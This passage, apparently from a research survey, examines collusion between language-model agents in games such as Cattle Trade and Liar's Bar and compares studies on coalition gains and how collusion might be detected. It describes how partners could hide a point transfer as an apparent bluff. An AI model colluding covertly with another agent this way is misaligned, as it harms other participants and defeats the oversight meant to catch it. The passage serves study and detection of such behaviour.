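Two players could gain many points by cooperating under this scoring. Suppose A has two completed sets, worth 800 and 650, and B has none. Each also holds two Horses, and all four make a set worth 1,000. If B wins A's Horses, B's score rises from 0 to 1,000. If A wins B's, A's score rises from 2,900 to 7,350. Partners who want the highest combined score would therefore want A to have all four. B could arrange this by accepting a face-down offer of worthless cards, and the favour would look the same in the record as a successful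 bluff by A.

Müller and Müller rank agents by their results against one another and track how efficiently each agent spends, how often it bluffs, and how it adjusts its bids during the game. None of these measures compares how an agent treats different opponents, so they don't test for collusion. But the benchmark records every bid, offer and counteroffer, so an analyst could check whether an agent accepts hidden offers from a particular opponent more often than similar offers from the other players.

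The agents' errors would complicate such a check. The language models sometimes bid against themselves, bid more money than they held, or started trades with no money. Two of the three simple programs outperformed most of the language models. As in a collusion table, a player who benefits from an agent's regular errors may look like its partner.

The benchmark's mixed games could serve as part of a control. In 168 of them, a single language model faced three of the programs, so it had no other language model to cooperate with. Its mistakes in those games show how much it gives away without a partner. The language models found the line-ups with two copies of the strongest program hardest. That program only tracks cards and budgets and follows fixed rules, so two similar opponents can make a game harder for an outsider without any agreement.

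### The experiments compared

The table compares the studies, none of which measured a coalition's gain against both an equilibrium and a control arm.

| Study and game | Players | Channel | Baseline | Measure | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Rudzicz, *Liar's Bar* | Four small models, two of them partners | Private messages | Same agents without a tool | Challenge rate, scores, equality | Partners' scores tripled; outsiders' scores did not fall | More runs, a neutral invitation, challenge rates by opponent, an equilibrium and a ceiling |
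| Zeng and Rudzicz, *Liar's Bar* | The same four | Private hints that tell partners to cooperate | Same agents without a tool | The same | Partners' scores nearly doubled; outsiders' scores rose slightly | The same advice given to one player alone |
| Agrawal and colleagues, double auction | Five sellers and five buyers | Messages among all sellers | Sessions without messages, and a price of $90 | Asks, trade prices, profits, ratings of plans | Slightly higher prices and lower profits for sellers, both uncertain | More sessions, and pressure without messages |
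| *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, sealed-bid auction | Three sellers and three buyers | Optional messages to anyone | None for prices | Another model's rating of illegality | High ratings in 19% to 75% of games, depending on the model | Competitive prices, and games without messages |
| Müller and Müller, *Cattle Trade* | Four language models, or one with three programs | None beyond the moves | Three simple programs, used to judge skill | Rank, spending, bluffing | Large differences in skill | Any comparison of how an agent treats different opponents |
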